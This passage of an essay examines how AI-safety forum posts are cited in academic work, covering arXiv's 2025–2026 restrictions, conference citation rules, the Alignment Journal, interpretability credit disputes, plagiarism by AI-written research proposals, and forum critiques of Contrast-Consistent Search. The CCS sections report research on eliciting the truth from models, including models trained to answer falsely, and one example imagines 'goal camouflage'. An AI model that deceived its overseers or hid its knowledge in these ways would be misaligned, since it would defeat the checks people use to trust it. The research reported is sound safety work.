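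David Manheim offered the Goodhart paper as a partial counterexample. Garrabrant's original post probably took much less than 300 hours of direct work, yet the paper had about 57 citations by the time of the debate. Manheim also helped Issa Rice turn a post about reasons for studying agent foundations into a preprint. Rice guessed that the post took under 20 hours to write, not counting reading and thinking done for a larger project, and logged 89 hours on the conversion. Manheim thought he added another 20 to 60 hours. By these figures, the conversion took at least five times as long as writing the post.

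Manheim considered much of that time well spent, because it went into new text, figures and citations. He saw little value in making the style more scholarly or fixing page margins. An author who uploads the post unchanged avoids all this work, but then has to get it past the moderators.

Neel Nanda tried to submit to arXiv a post he had written with Tom Lieberum about "grokking", in which a neural network first memorises its training examples and then, after much more training, suddenly learns the general rule behind them. The post explained how a small network did this for a kind of clock arithmetic. Nanda first submitted it as a PDF, which arXiv rejected. An arXiv moderator had reportedly liked the content, so other users blamed the formatting. Nanda then paid someone about $200 to convert the post to LaTeX, the typesetting system most machine learning authors use, but arXiv rejected that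 version too, without giving a reason.

The second rejection makes it less likely that formatting was the reason, though a neatly typeset post may still not read like a paper. In January 2023 Nanda, Lieberum and three co-authors released a conventional paper on the work, *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. arXiv accepted it and ICLR published it that year, so the research was clearly suitable for both.

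Other authors had mixed experiences with arXiv. One user formatted a Word document to look like LaTeX and had no trouble. Manheim had posted papers without a university affiliation, including one he later regarded as poor. But arXiv rejected a PDF of the blog series "Intro to Brain-Like AGI Safety", and its author could only guess whether the moderators disliked the single-column layout, the casual tone and funny pictures, or the unusual mix of subjects. The author put it on OSF, another repository, instead. arXiv often doesn't explain its rejections, so we can't tell from these cases what the moderators objected to, only that they can reject a post that other researchers think highly of.

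### arXiv's newer restrictions

At the end of October 2025, arXiv made this route harder for conceptual work. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), its computer science category now accepts review articles and position papers only after a journal or conference has peer reviewed and accepted them. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's library explains that moderators could previously admit such papers at their discretion. arXiv said it made the change because of a flood of submissions, which language models had worsened by making papers without new results easy to write. Authors must now submit proof of acceptance with the paper, and The Decoder, an AI news site, reports that arXiv will probably reject papers without it.

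An essay about how AI systems might come to deceive people probably can't go straight to arXiv if a moderator classes it as a position paper, though a post with a theorem or an experiment still can. In the 2022 debate, Hendrycks recommended arXiv's Computers and Society section for conceptual work, but that section is part of the computer science category, so the new rule applies there too.

The rule could have changed how researchers cited Ngo's argument. His preprint appeared more than a year before ICLR accepted the paper. If the rule had existed in 2022 and a moderator had classified the preprint as a position paper, researchers who wanted to cite the argument in the meantime would have had only the forum post. Some might have cited it, which would have made the link to the forum easier to trace, but others would probably have cited nothing.

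University researchers have alternatives. For example, the Stanford Digital Repository invites Stanford authors affected by the rule to deposit their papers and receive a DOI immediately. An independent forum writer needs a repository open to everyone, and won't reach the readers who browse arXiv daily.

*Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) announced a second restriction, a limit on how many papers each person can submit to arXiv. It began on 1 October 2026 and applies in every subject. arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, compared with 20,569 in September 2024 and 9,869 in September 2016. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. Boboris calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

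According to Avasthi (2026), each submitter may send at most two papers a month and have at most three active at once, and rejected submissions count towards the total. Avasthi criticizes both restrictions. The blogger telescoper (2026) points out that the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so large teams can take turns.

A forum author who works alone has no co-authors to share the submitting with, so arXiv's limit of two submissions a month applies to all of their work. Two failed attempts in the same month, like Nanda's with the grokking post, would use up the allowance and leave nothing on arXiv. The limit also rules out an idea from the 2022 debate, paying someone to convert and submit other people's posts in bulk, because one person can now submit at most 24 papers a year, including any that arXiv rejects.

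Avasthi objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than on how much science people are doing. The objection has some force, because a numerical limit applies equally to careful and careless papers. But submissions have doubled in two years, and without a limit volunteers would probably have to read each one less carefully, which wouldn't obviously help an unusual paper adapted from a post.

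### What conferences require authors to cite

Conference rules are less strict about informal sources than some authors seem to fear. NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) all consider work that is already public as a preprint. None of them counts references towards the page limit, so lack of space is a poor reason to leave out a citation to a post.

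The rules do protect authors who overlook recent work. For NeurIPS 2025, which had a May deadline, reviewers should not reject a submission because of a comparison with papers that appeared online after 1 March. Under ICLR's reviewer guide for the same year, authors don't have to compare their work with papers published shortly before the deadline, and may be excused for not knowing about papers that are only on arXiv. ACL treats anything from the last three months as contemporaneous. It expects authors to know the relevant reviewed literature but is more lenient about unreviewed work.

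These exceptions cover work that the authors didn't know about or had no time to test, but not work that they used. NeurIPS stated explicitly in 2025 that any paper that influenced a submission counts as prior work, however recent it is, and that the authors must cite it. The rule refers to papers, so an author who wanted to leave out a forum post could claim that it doesn't apply, but the reasoning behind it plainly covers posts too.

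Authors may still worry about how a reviewer will react. The user who opened the 2022 debate argued that a paper aimed at machine learning venues gains credibility by citing arXiv instead of the forums. Another user wanted researchers to be able to share alignment work without seeming to belong to a "somewhat weird group". Neither described a rule or gave an example of a reviewer who had objected.

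YaRN cites several Reddit posts and ICLR still accepted it, so citing forums doesn't always lead to rejection. But reviewers may still be prejudiced against such citations, and YaRN's results may have been strong enough to outweigh that. A fair test would be to give similar reviewers the same manuscript with or without its forum references and compare their scores.

Anonymous review creates a more practical problem. These conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, so authors have to leave out acknowledgements and refer to their own earlier work in the third person. Using the third person doesn't hide much if the earlier work is a post that makes the same argument under the author's real name. Some authors may therefore drop the reference until the conference accepts the paper, and then have to remember to restore it, along with their thanks to any commenters who helped.

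Later authors can follow the rules and still lose the link between a paper and the post its idea came from. ACL's policy asks authors to cite the reviewed version of a preprint, either in addition to the preprint or instead of it. This is sensible because the reviewed version may correct mistakes. But authors who treat posts the same way may cite only the paper.

### Reviewed blog posts and rolling review

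ICLR has run a peer-reviewed track for blog posts since 2022. The track began with posts about papers that ICLR had already published, so it suited explanations, criticism and failed attempts to repeat a result, all of which are hard to publish as ordinary papers. It suited new ideas from forums less well, because they had no earlier ICLR paper to discuss.

A venue willing to consider an unusual argument still has to find people who can judge it. Reinforcement Learning Journal (2026) describes how a single yearly deadline makes this harder. The editors had to assign all the reviewers at once, so they ended up choosing people who were available but did not necessarily know the subject. They also had to announce every decision on the same day, even when a paper needed more discussion. In October 2026 the journal began accepting papers throughout the year. This could help papers that grew out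 of posts, since a reviewer from another specialism may not know the forum's terms or the arguments behind them.

### The Alignment Journal

A new journal is meant for alignment work that needs closer checking than a forum provides but doesn't fit a machine learning conference. Its founders announced it in 2026, and MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Alignment Journal* on 22 October that it was open for submissions. In an earlier account of their plans, the founders complained that conferences put too much weight on short-term gains in what models can do, and that traditional journals are often unfamiliar with the alignment literature. Both complaints are plausible, though the founders have an obvious interest in finding fault with other venues.

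The journal pays its reviewers. The founders' early plans put the fee at roughly $500 to $2,000 per review, and they gave an example of how they might calculate it:

Fee = ($100 + $20 per page) × quality multiplier + $100 per week early + $300 for writing the public summary

A reviewer would earn $600 for a standard review of a 20-page paper delivered a week before the four-week deadline. An excellent review has a multiplier of 2, so a reviewer who delivered one two weeks early and also wrote the summary would earn $1,500. Some government employees and foreign students can't accept the money. The founders expect to adjust the scheme and may drop it if it has bad effects.

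Reviewers stay anonymous while they assess a paper. Under the founders' plans, the journal names them by default if it accepts the paper, which gives them public credit for careful work. One reviewer also writes a short guide that covers the paper's strengths and weaknesses, how it relates to earlier work, and who should read it. The founders first called this a "reviewer abstract", but MacKinlay and colleagues now call it a "review summary".

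The organisers of a related conference tried the idea on its 2025 proceedings, paying reviewers an extra $100 for each summary. One reviewer, summarising a decision theory paper by Abram Demski, praised its new definition of a fair decision problem but warned that the theorems rested on strong assumptions and that readers hoping for surprising mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic". An ordinary conference paper wouldn't include this warning, and although a comment thread might, readers would have to find it.

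The summary still preserves only part of the discussion. The review is confidential, and rejected papers get no published summary, so any good criticism of them stays private. Authors can ask for changes to a summary and withdraw the paper if they can't agree on the wording. The founders reported very little conflict over this in their trial.

The journal's editors would still reject many posts. They want claims that would matter even without any particular model or dataset, such as a theorem or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". Garrabrant's taxonomy of Goodhart's law might qualify. The logit lens post probably wouldn't, because the editors decline reports of what someone found inside a model that make no formal claim about what such findings can establish. Cotra's sandwiching proposal would be a borderline case, since they also decline research agendas without a strong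 technical or conceptual contribution.

They do welcome negative results, including failed attempts to formalise an idea, if the author can explain why they failed. That could preserve some of the dead ends that authors usually leave out.

The journal also expects every submission to be available on arXiv or one of a few other preprint servers. This could block a computer science position paper, because arXiv would wait for the journal to accept it while the journal waited for the preprint. The editors avoid this by making exceptions for types of paper that the appropriate server doesn't allow.

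The Alignment Journal's site lists four papers under review and none as published. One is a survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI, and arXiv's computer science category now accepts surveys only after peer review. Together, the four papers have three of the nine reviewers they need, and researchers can nominate themselves for the other six places.

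## Who gains and loses credit?

When researchers cite a later paper or survey instead of the original post, the later work's writers get the citations. The post's author loses credit unless they also co-wrote the later work. Garrabrant co-wrote the paper on his own Goodhart taxonomy, so its citations count for him too. But nostalgebraist apparently has no such paper on the logit lens, so a researcher who uses it and cites only the tuned lens paper adds nothing to nostalgebraist's citation count.

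Even a direct citation may not help the post's writer much, because the databases that count citations mostly cover papers. In the invented example of "goal camouflage", 120 papers cite the post and 180 cite only the later paper. A database with no record of the post would show at least 180 citations for the later paper and none of the post's 120.

A blogger who writes under a pseudonym can't put a well-cited post on a CV without revealing that they wrote it. The Reddit users who wrote YaRN got around this by putting their real names on the paper. But some people use a pseudonym so that employers won't connect them with their posts, and a citation to the username may be all the credit they want.

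Meng and colleagues measured how citations shift to later works in physics, but an effect on careers is only plausible. Universities and public funders look at publication lists, so a researcher with three influential posts and no papers probably looks weaker to them than one with three papers that developed the ideas in those posts. Nobody seems to have compared the careers of such researchers, which would be difficult because many people who write posts instead of papers don't want academic jobs. Some alignment organisations also read the forums, and a good post may well help its author more with them than a minor conference paper would.

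### Posts that leave out academic work

Academics in turn complain that forum writers rename or repeat published research without citing it. The best-documented dispute is about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a model's behaviour from its internal parts.

Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, trace the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in a series of posts by OpenAI researchers that began in March 2020. At the time, Olah worked on image models, which researchers usually explained by highlighting the pixels that mattered most to a decision. The term distinguished this from a different approach, working out what neurons and the connections between them compute, which was new in computer vision. In 2021 Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models. Academics had been studying neurons and internal representations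 in those models since about 2016 and had had their own workshop since 2018.

Until mid-2023, most mechanistic researchers shared their work through blogs, forums, chat servers and invitation-only workshops. Some opposed formal publication because they thought it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many academics therefore didn't know this community was growing. The readings on language models in popular guides for newcomers went back only to 2021 or 2022.

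In one such guide, written in 2022, Neel Nanda credited activation patching to ROME, a 2022 paper on editing facts stored in a model. Activation patching copies internal values from one run of a model into another to see what changes. Saphra and Wiegreffe point out that two other teams had already applied it to neural networks in 2020. Nanda also classed the technique as mechanistic, but not ROME itself. By then, "mechanistic" partly described which community a paper came from.

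When mechanistic interpretability researchers began submitting to conferences, academics complained on social media that they were overlooking earlier work. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". Probing is an older method that trains a small classifier to read information from a model's internal values. Yonatan Belinkov wrote that one research paper had ignored about five years of relevant work, so the habit isn't confined to blog and forum posts.

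Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, had made a similar criticism on the Alignment Forum in February 2023. Casper had often heard people in the field advise junior researchers to start projects instead of reading much. Only four of the 21 subsections in a survey of interpretability research that Casper had co-written drew largely on the AI safety community's work. This is a rough measure because Casper and the other authors chose the subsections.

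Casper's most detailed example was neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues called them "polysemantic" and suggested that they result from "superposition", in which a network represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. Machine learning researchers had studied a closely related problem as "entanglement" since at least 2012. A 2016 paper on word embeddings had already used both "polysemous" and "superposition", and in 1989 Simon Thorpe had described codes of this kind in neuroscience. Olah's group mentioned the entanglement research in 2020 without citing any of it. Casper argued that, because of the new vocabulary, two groups were working on the same problem under different names.

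The group's citations improved later, as Casper acknowledged. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, said that superposition wasn't a new idea and related it to neuroscience and to an established field of mathematics.

It is harder to judge whether the old and new terms mean the same thing. Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, argued that the neuroscientists' term covers two separate strategies, superposition and composition. Suppose a network has to represent four colours and four shapes. With superposition, it can use four neurons, each either on or off, and give each of the 16 coloured shapes its own pattern. This saves neurons, but no neuron stands for "red", and later neurons can't easily pick out everything red. With composition, the network uses eight neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, so it can combine a colour with a shape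 and keep each part readable.

If the two strategies compete, as Olah argues, the new word is useful because it distinguishes between them, while "distributed representation" covers both. Olah did not claim to have noticed this first and asked readers to send earlier sources. But the note compares superposition with the neuroscientists' idea and doesn't discuss entanglement, so it doesn't answer Casper's main example.

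Lee Sharkey, who works in mechanistic interpretability, concedes in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the field inherits almost all its concepts and methods from neuroscience and connectionism, an older tradition of modelling the mind with networks. Neuroscientists had reported neurons with mixed responses since perhaps 1998, yet such neurons caused a crisis when mechanistic interpretability researchers encountered them two decades later. Even so, Sharkey doubted that knowing the older work would have saved "a huge amount of time". This is an informed guess, and nobody has measured how much work the field repeated.

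Other forum users defended reinvention. One replied to Casper that renaming an idea or starting from scratch can help a field progress, and that two groups working on the same topic seldom do exactly the same technical work. Both points are reasonable, but neither justifies leaving out an earlier source that the writers already know.

In many of these cases, the writer hadn't read the earlier academic work, so these aren't strictly examples of uncited influence. The academics still lose credit in much the same way, because later readers learn the idea from the post and cite the forum community for it.

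The academics may have gained too. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, who come from the academic side, the newcomers made interpretability popular, and charities linked to effective altruism gave millions of dollars in grants for mechanistic work. Many academics have since adopted the "mechanistic" label. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) notes that researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method, although it is older than the term. Surveys can also restore credit. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) includes research from as early as 1986 in the field's history.

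### AI systems as intermediaries

Even when everyone involved is honest, a language model can pass on a forum idea without its source. The best evidence that this happens comes from ideas in papers rather than forums. For *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi asked 13 experts to examine 50 AI-written research documents: 36 new proposals on subjects the experts knew well, four proposals that an earlier study had published as examples, and ten papers from an automated system called The AI Scientist. They told the experts to presume plagiarism and look for the source. A document scored 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers step by step, and 4 if a large part of it came from two or three. Gupta and Pruthi then asked the people who wrote those earlier papers whether they agreed.

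The authors confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 of the 50 documents (24 per cent). The total is 18 (36 per cent) including the cases in which Gupta and Pruthi couldn't reach the authors. One proposal described a "resonance graph" that was a published paper's "weighted adjacency matrix", and the rest of the proposal's method matched too. Experts in the earlier study had missed this, probably because nobody had asked them to look for copying. The software that produced the proposals checked them for plagiarism but discarded only about 1 per cent.

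With so few documents, the true rate could be anywhere from about 14 to 37 per cent. The study also had no comparison group of proposals written by people, and experts told to presume plagiarism might have found some in those too. The earlier papers' authors had some interest in agreeing that a machine had copied their work, although in four cases they lowered the score by two points or more. The model that produced the new proposals, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date. On the other hand, the experts compared the documents only with papers, so an idea taken from a blog or forum post would have passed as original.

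*LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026) calls the problem "automated plagiarism", meaning misattribution caused by how models generate text, not by anyone's intent. Models certainly reproduce passages from their training data. The claim that they also reproduce ideas is partly an expectation, though Gupta and Pruthi's results support it.

*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) predicts that if originators stop getting credit, researchers will put less effort into new ideas and more into recombining old ones. This prediction comes from a standard model of incentives, not from measurement. The paper also describes the break in attribution as new in kind, which seems overstated, since attribution is also lost when a colleague repeats a forum idea over lunch without saying where it came from. The bigger change is in scale, because one model can pass the same idea to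 thousands of people.

Asking the model for references doesn't solve the problem. In *Large Language Models Reflect Human Citation Patterns with a Heightened Citation Bias*, Algaba, Mazijn and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4 the introductions of 166 machine learning papers that had appeared after its training data ended. They removed the references and asked GPT-4 to suggest some. About 64 per cent of its suggestions matched a real work in Semantic Scholar, an academic search engine. The median citation count of those works was 1,326 higher than that of the papers' own references. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for year, venue, title length and number of authors, and results were similar for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

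A model with this bias will tend to suggest the famous later paper instead of the obscure source. But the study can't show how models treat posts, because Algaba and colleagues searched only Semantic Scholar to check whether each reference existed. If GPT-4 had suggested a real blog post that wasn't listed there, they would have counted it as non-existent. The models also worked from memory, whereas current systems can search the web and may find the post itself. Nobody seems to have tested how often they then cite it.

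### Tracing a model's answer to its training data

If developers could identify the training texts behind an answer, researchers could cite them. OLMoTrace, a tool from Ai2, searches a model's training data for exact matches to runs of words in its output. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with some names changed. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens. On snippets longer than 15 tokens, it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method at ranking the true source, because every changed name interrupted the match. Rewording a post would presumably have the same effect.

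Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) tried to find the sources of reworded text in *DataDignity*. They further trained nine language models on a collection called FakeWiki, so they knew which document each answer came from. The best ordinary search method ranked the source in its top ten 37.3 per cent of the time, compared with 52.2 per cent for a ranking model trained for the task. Finding the source of a forum idea would probably be harder, because real training data may contain dozens of restatements of it. Li and colleagues also warn that a document can resemble an answer without supporting it.

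Another approach is to build models that identify their sources as they generate text. *Prototype Language Models* (2026) proposes that a memorised passage should be traced to a few documents and a stock phrase to many, so that nobody mistakes boilerplate for the influence of one source.

Finding a matching post in a model's training data shows that the model could have learned the idea from that post. The model may have learned it elsewhere, though, and the post may not be the earliest source. Showing that the researcher got the idea from the model would also require a record of their conversation. Most companies keep the training data of their leading models secret, so a match with a public webpage doesn't prove that the page was in those models' data.

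### Remedies

A post is easier to credit if it stays available. About half of the grey literature links in the software engineering reviews that Kamei and colleagues studied were dead. Posts on LessWrong may survive better, since the site is still running, but a personal blog can disappear when its owner stops paying for the domain. An author can save the post in a public web archive on the day they cite it and put both links in the reference. This also preserves the wording the author saw, in case someone edits the post later. An archived copy may miss some of the comments, so an author citing a comment may want to check that it was saved.

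Saphra and Wiegreffe cited tweets and, with permission, printed the text of several in their reference list, so readers can still find it if the account disappears. They also cited pseudonymous writers by username.

Bloggers can help by putting a ready-made reference at the end of each post, with the name they want people to use, the date and a permanent link. Authors would probably copy it, since they already copy one another's references, including the misprints. This would also prevent mistakes such as naming the Alignment Forum as the author of a post, but it wouldn't make databases count the citation.

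Acknowledgements suit smaller contributions, such as a helpful comment, and influences the author isn't sure about. They are easy to add, but databases generally don't count them. Contributor statements are more precise. Elhage and colleagues included one for their 16 authors, which gives readers more information than the order of the names does. Such statements normally cover only a paper's own authors, but a team could add that the main idea came from a particular commenter.

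*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends describing the AI's contribution in more detail than "used AI" and keeping the prompts, the papers the model retrieved, its outputs and the changes people made. These records would show which ideas came from the model, but usually not where the model learned them. Few researchers are likely to keep them for every casual conversation with a chatbot.

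Searching for posts before submission is the only one of these remedies that helps authors who don't know they owe anyone credit. They should search for a plain description of the idea as well as its name, and take particular care to check suggestions from AI systems. Forum writers have the same duty towards papers, but they have the advantage that readers can point out an earlier source the day a post appears.

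### Does it matter who was first?

Researchers can fairly reply that nobody can cite everything. At the end of the 2023 note, Olah thanked 13 people by name and added that conversations with too many others to list had influenced the ideas. A complete list would have been of little use to readers. But the cases above mostly involve borrowing something specific, such as a term, a formula or the design of an experiment, and conference page limits leave room to cite the source.

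Testing an idea can also matter more than having it first. Belrose and colleagues tried the logit lens on more models, found where it failed and built a better version. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the method needs their paper more than the original post, so it seems right that they get more of the credit. That doesn't justify leaving out the post, since citing it takes nothing from the people who did the testing and leads readers to things the paper leaves out, such as the comment about Kao and colleagues' earlier work.

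## How well are arguments in posts checked?

Some posts are checked more closely than a conference paper and others aren't checked at all, depending on who happens to read them. Peer review is more dependable because organisers assign people to read each paper, but reviewers still miss many problems. In one well-documented case, forum users found problems in a paper that a leading conference had accepted, and later experiments supported their main objection.

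### The checks that posts and papers receive

| Check | Forum post | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| Readers | Anyone who is interested | Several assigned reviewers, then anyone |
| Expertise | Depends on who turns up | Organisers try to match reviewers to the subject |
| Pressure to reply | Only social, since authors can ignore comments | Strong before acceptance, weak afterwards |
| Code | A reader may decide to run it | Reviewers may look at it but seldom have to run it |
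| Corrections | Comments stay below the text, but edits may leave no visible trace | arXiv keeps every version, while the proceedings rarely change |

Papers can also benefit from comments. A forum user found a mistake in a paper on sparse autoencoders, which are tools for separating the features inside a model. Rajamanoharan, a co-author, then posted draft corrections to the equations and a revised figure, and promised to update the arXiv version.

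LessWrong readers vote on posts, and the total, called karma, affects how prominently the site shows them. Karma measures how much readers approve of a post more than how well they have checked its argument. In a February 2025 copy of the site's *Academic Papers* page, one detailed criticism of a paper had 50 points and no comments. Experienced users' votes count for more, so 50 points can come from far fewer than 50 people.

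Acceptance by a conference is a noisy signal too. In 2021, NeurIPS sent a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 23 per cent of these papers. About half of the list of accepted papers would have changed if NeurIPS had repeated the process.

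Review usually doesn't change a paper's conclusions either. *Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) compared the abstracts of biomedical preprints with the published versions. The wording of the conclusions changed in about 17 per cent of abstracts on COVID-19 and 7 per cent of the others, but most of these changes didn't alter what the paper concluded. Review may still have been useful, since a reviewer can confirm that a paper is sound. The study left out preprints that no journal had published, which probably included some of the worst.

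### A method for finding what a model treats as true

In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tried to find out what a language model treats as true from its internal activations rather than its answers. They also wanted to avoid training on answers that people had marked as correct, because people may be unable to judge the answers of a more capable model.

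Their method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts by giving each yes-no question both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". The model processes both versions, and the researchers record its internal values for each. They subtract the average of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No", so that the word itself makes less difference. They then train a probe on these values to give each version a probability of being true. Training minimises this loss:

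Loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

Here p(yes) is the probability that the "Yes" version is true, and p(no) is the probability that the "No" version is true. The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1, and the second penalises hedging. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while one that always gives 0.5 and 0.5 is consistent but has a loss of 0.25. To answer a question, CCS averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). In the first example this gives 0.85, so the answer is yes.

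On ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after a correction for bias towards one answer. A probe trained on correct answers reached 83.7 per cent. When the researchers tried to mislead the models by putting wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, but the accuracy of CCS stayed above 80 per cent.

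Burns and colleagues argued that CCS works because truth is consistent in a way that few other features of a model are. ICLR accepted their paper as a poster for its 2023 conference.

### The forum's objections

Robert Huben questioned this argument in December 2022 in *My Reservations about Discovering Latent Knowledge*, the post with 50 points and no comments. He argued that language models are good at role play, so a model may represent what many kinds of people believe. An anarchist's beliefs and a monarchist's can each be consistent, and CCS has no way to single out the model's own. Burns had suggested that a model would have only a few such "truth-like" features, but Huben thought there could be hundreds. Huben accepted that the model's own knowledge might give the strongest signal and asked for an experiment to test this.

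Huben also pointed out that the misleading prompts had significantly harmed only one of the six models, so the test gave little evidence that CCS had an advantage on the other five.

In March 2023, Fabien Roger reran the researchers' experiments for his post *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* and reported "major bugs" in their released code. He found that untrained probes with random settings averaged 75 per cent accuracy on some easy datasets, partly because the evaluation reversed a probe's answers whenever the probe scored below 50 per cent. He then trained a series of probes, forcing each to use a different direction in the model's internal values from all the earlier ones. At least 20 were nearly as accurate as the first.

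One of the paper's authors replied point by point. The author agreed that random probes were a better baseline than guessing, but noted that going from 75 to 95 per cent accuracy removes four fifths of the errors. The author also doubted that the 20 probes had found 20 different things, because the probes might all sort statements into the same two groups. This was a good reply, since Huben was worried about features that give different answers.

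Roger had also found that a graph of the method's results used training data, which the paper didn't mention. The author conceded the omission, and the caption now specifies the training data. On new data, the probe was sometimes so confidently inconsistent that its loss was higher than if it had always answered 0.4. The author considered accuracy more important than loss, which is reasonable if the goal is only to get correct answers. But the high loss weakens the claim that CCS finds something with the logical structure of truth.

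### The experiments that followed

A year after Huben's post, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, mostly from Google DeepMind, tested the objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023). They first proved that any yes-no feature can satisfy the CCS loss perfectly. Suppose half the questions end with "banana" and half with "shed". A probe could set p(yes) to 1 and p(no) to 0 for every "banana" question, and do the reverse for every "shed" question. Both terms of the loss would then be zero, even though the probe ignores everything in the question except its last word.

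This proves that such a probe would get a perfect score, but not that training would produce one. To test whether it would, Farquhar and colleagues added "banana" or "shed" at random to film reviews and trained CCS to judge whether each review was positive. Its accuracy fell to 50 per cent, no better than chance. In many runs, the probe instead perfectly separated the reviews with "banana" from those with "shed".

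A more realistic test inserted the opinion of a character called Alice, again at random. CCS and two standard methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's. The prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, which made the opinion hard to ignore. A subtler version described Alice as someone who dislikes capitalism and always gives wrong answers about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave Alice's wrong answers about companies, but the standard methods were less affected.

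These results support Huben's objection that CCS can find something other than the model's knowledge. The evidence that CCS finds a character's beliefs is weaker because, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probe in the first Alice test may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice.

They also examined whether the consistency rule mattered. They credit Scott Emmons with noticing in the original paper's results that a standard method without the rule was 97 to 98 per cent as effective as CCS. They found largely the same in their own experiments, so most of the benefit seems to come from pairing the two answers.

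The team's paper cites Huben, Roger and Emmons, so its readers can find the earlier criticism. In a companion post, *Discussion*, Kenton reports a poll of five of the authors. They put the chance that CCS would not directly help alignment above 95 per cent, and gave 70 per cent for similar methods.

Some later work was more encouraging. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) tested models that researchers had trained to give false answers in certain contexts. Probes on the middle layers, including ones trained without correct answers, often still tracked the truth. Schouten and Bloem (2025) describe the CCS loss as "only partially understood" and propose a version they can solve directly.

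### A problem that forum users found early

Angsten and Hays (2023) found another weakness while trying to replicate the original results, which they describe in *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*. Burns and colleagues had used equal numbers of questions for each right answer. If the right answer is always "yes", every "Yes" version is true and every "No" version is false. Subtracting each group's average then removes the difference between true and false as well as the difference between the words.

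Angsten and Hays found that performance on film reviews fell considerably once the split reached 20 to 80. On another dataset, this happened only once it reached 10 to 90. This matters in practice because someone checking an AI's plans for catastrophic ones would hope that nearly all the answers were "no". Angsten and Hays described themselves as new to alignment research, and their post apparently received only 6 points.

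Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), a team that included Roger, tested the same problem on newer models. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, they wrote that they knew of no earlier work on steering models with imbalanced data and no supervision. Angsten and Hays's post seems to be an example of such work and had been public for over two years, so even specialists could apparently overlook a useful result.

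Canavan and colleagues tested CCS along with other methods, and none was reliable. When they tried to find out whether politicians' statements were factually correct, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning instead. In a summary on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, they warn that such failures could go unnoticed in real use, because people would use these methods when they had no correct answers to check the results against.

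### A claim that spread before anyone checked it

In November 2022 janus, who wrote the "Simulators" post, published "Mysteries of mode collapse due to RLHF" on LessWrong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. janus had noticed that OpenAI's text-davinci-002 kept giving much the same answer to requests with many good answers, such as for a random number, and attributed this to RLHF.

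Several well-informed people then told janus that OpenAI hadn't used RLHF to train that model. OpenAI's documentation later confirmed that it had used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate chosen examples. janus added a correction at the top of the post and removed RLHF from the title. janus said they had discussed the model's odd behaviour "due to RLHF" with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had contradicted them.

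The broader suspicion about RLHF was better supported. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) compared RLHF with supervised fine-tuning and found that RLHF made a model's outputs considerably less varied. The model in which janus had described this effect, however, was trained without RLHF.

### How an untested claim gains authority

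Citations can make a guess look like an established result. Suppose a post suggests, from three examples, that goal camouflage is more common in larger models. A paper on another subject mentions this in its introduction and cites the post. A second paper then cites the first for the claim, so its readers see a peer-reviewed source. But the first paper's reviewers probably concentrated on its experiments and never opened the post.

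If the paper doesn't cite the post, its reviewers are even less likely to find the problem. They can't see that the claim rests on three examples, or read a comment explaining why those examples were misleading. They may still ask for evidence if the claim surprises them, but they probably won't if it is familiar, especially if they have heard it from colleagues who read the same forum.

### How researchers judge blog posts

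*Practitioner-generated blog posts as evidence for software engineering research* (Rainer and Williams, 2020) analysed a survey of 44 software engineering researchers and found no clear agreement on how credible blog posts are or how to judge them. Most answers amounted to "it depends". Some respondents also made claims without citations or much reasoning, as blogs are often criticised for doing.

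Rainer and Williams reviewed earlier research and found that people who used blog posts as data tended not to evaluate the posts' quality after selecting them. They proposed a preliminary checklist for doing so. The survey is small and covers a different field, so machine learning researchers may have other views, particularly since they are used to reading unreviewed preprints.

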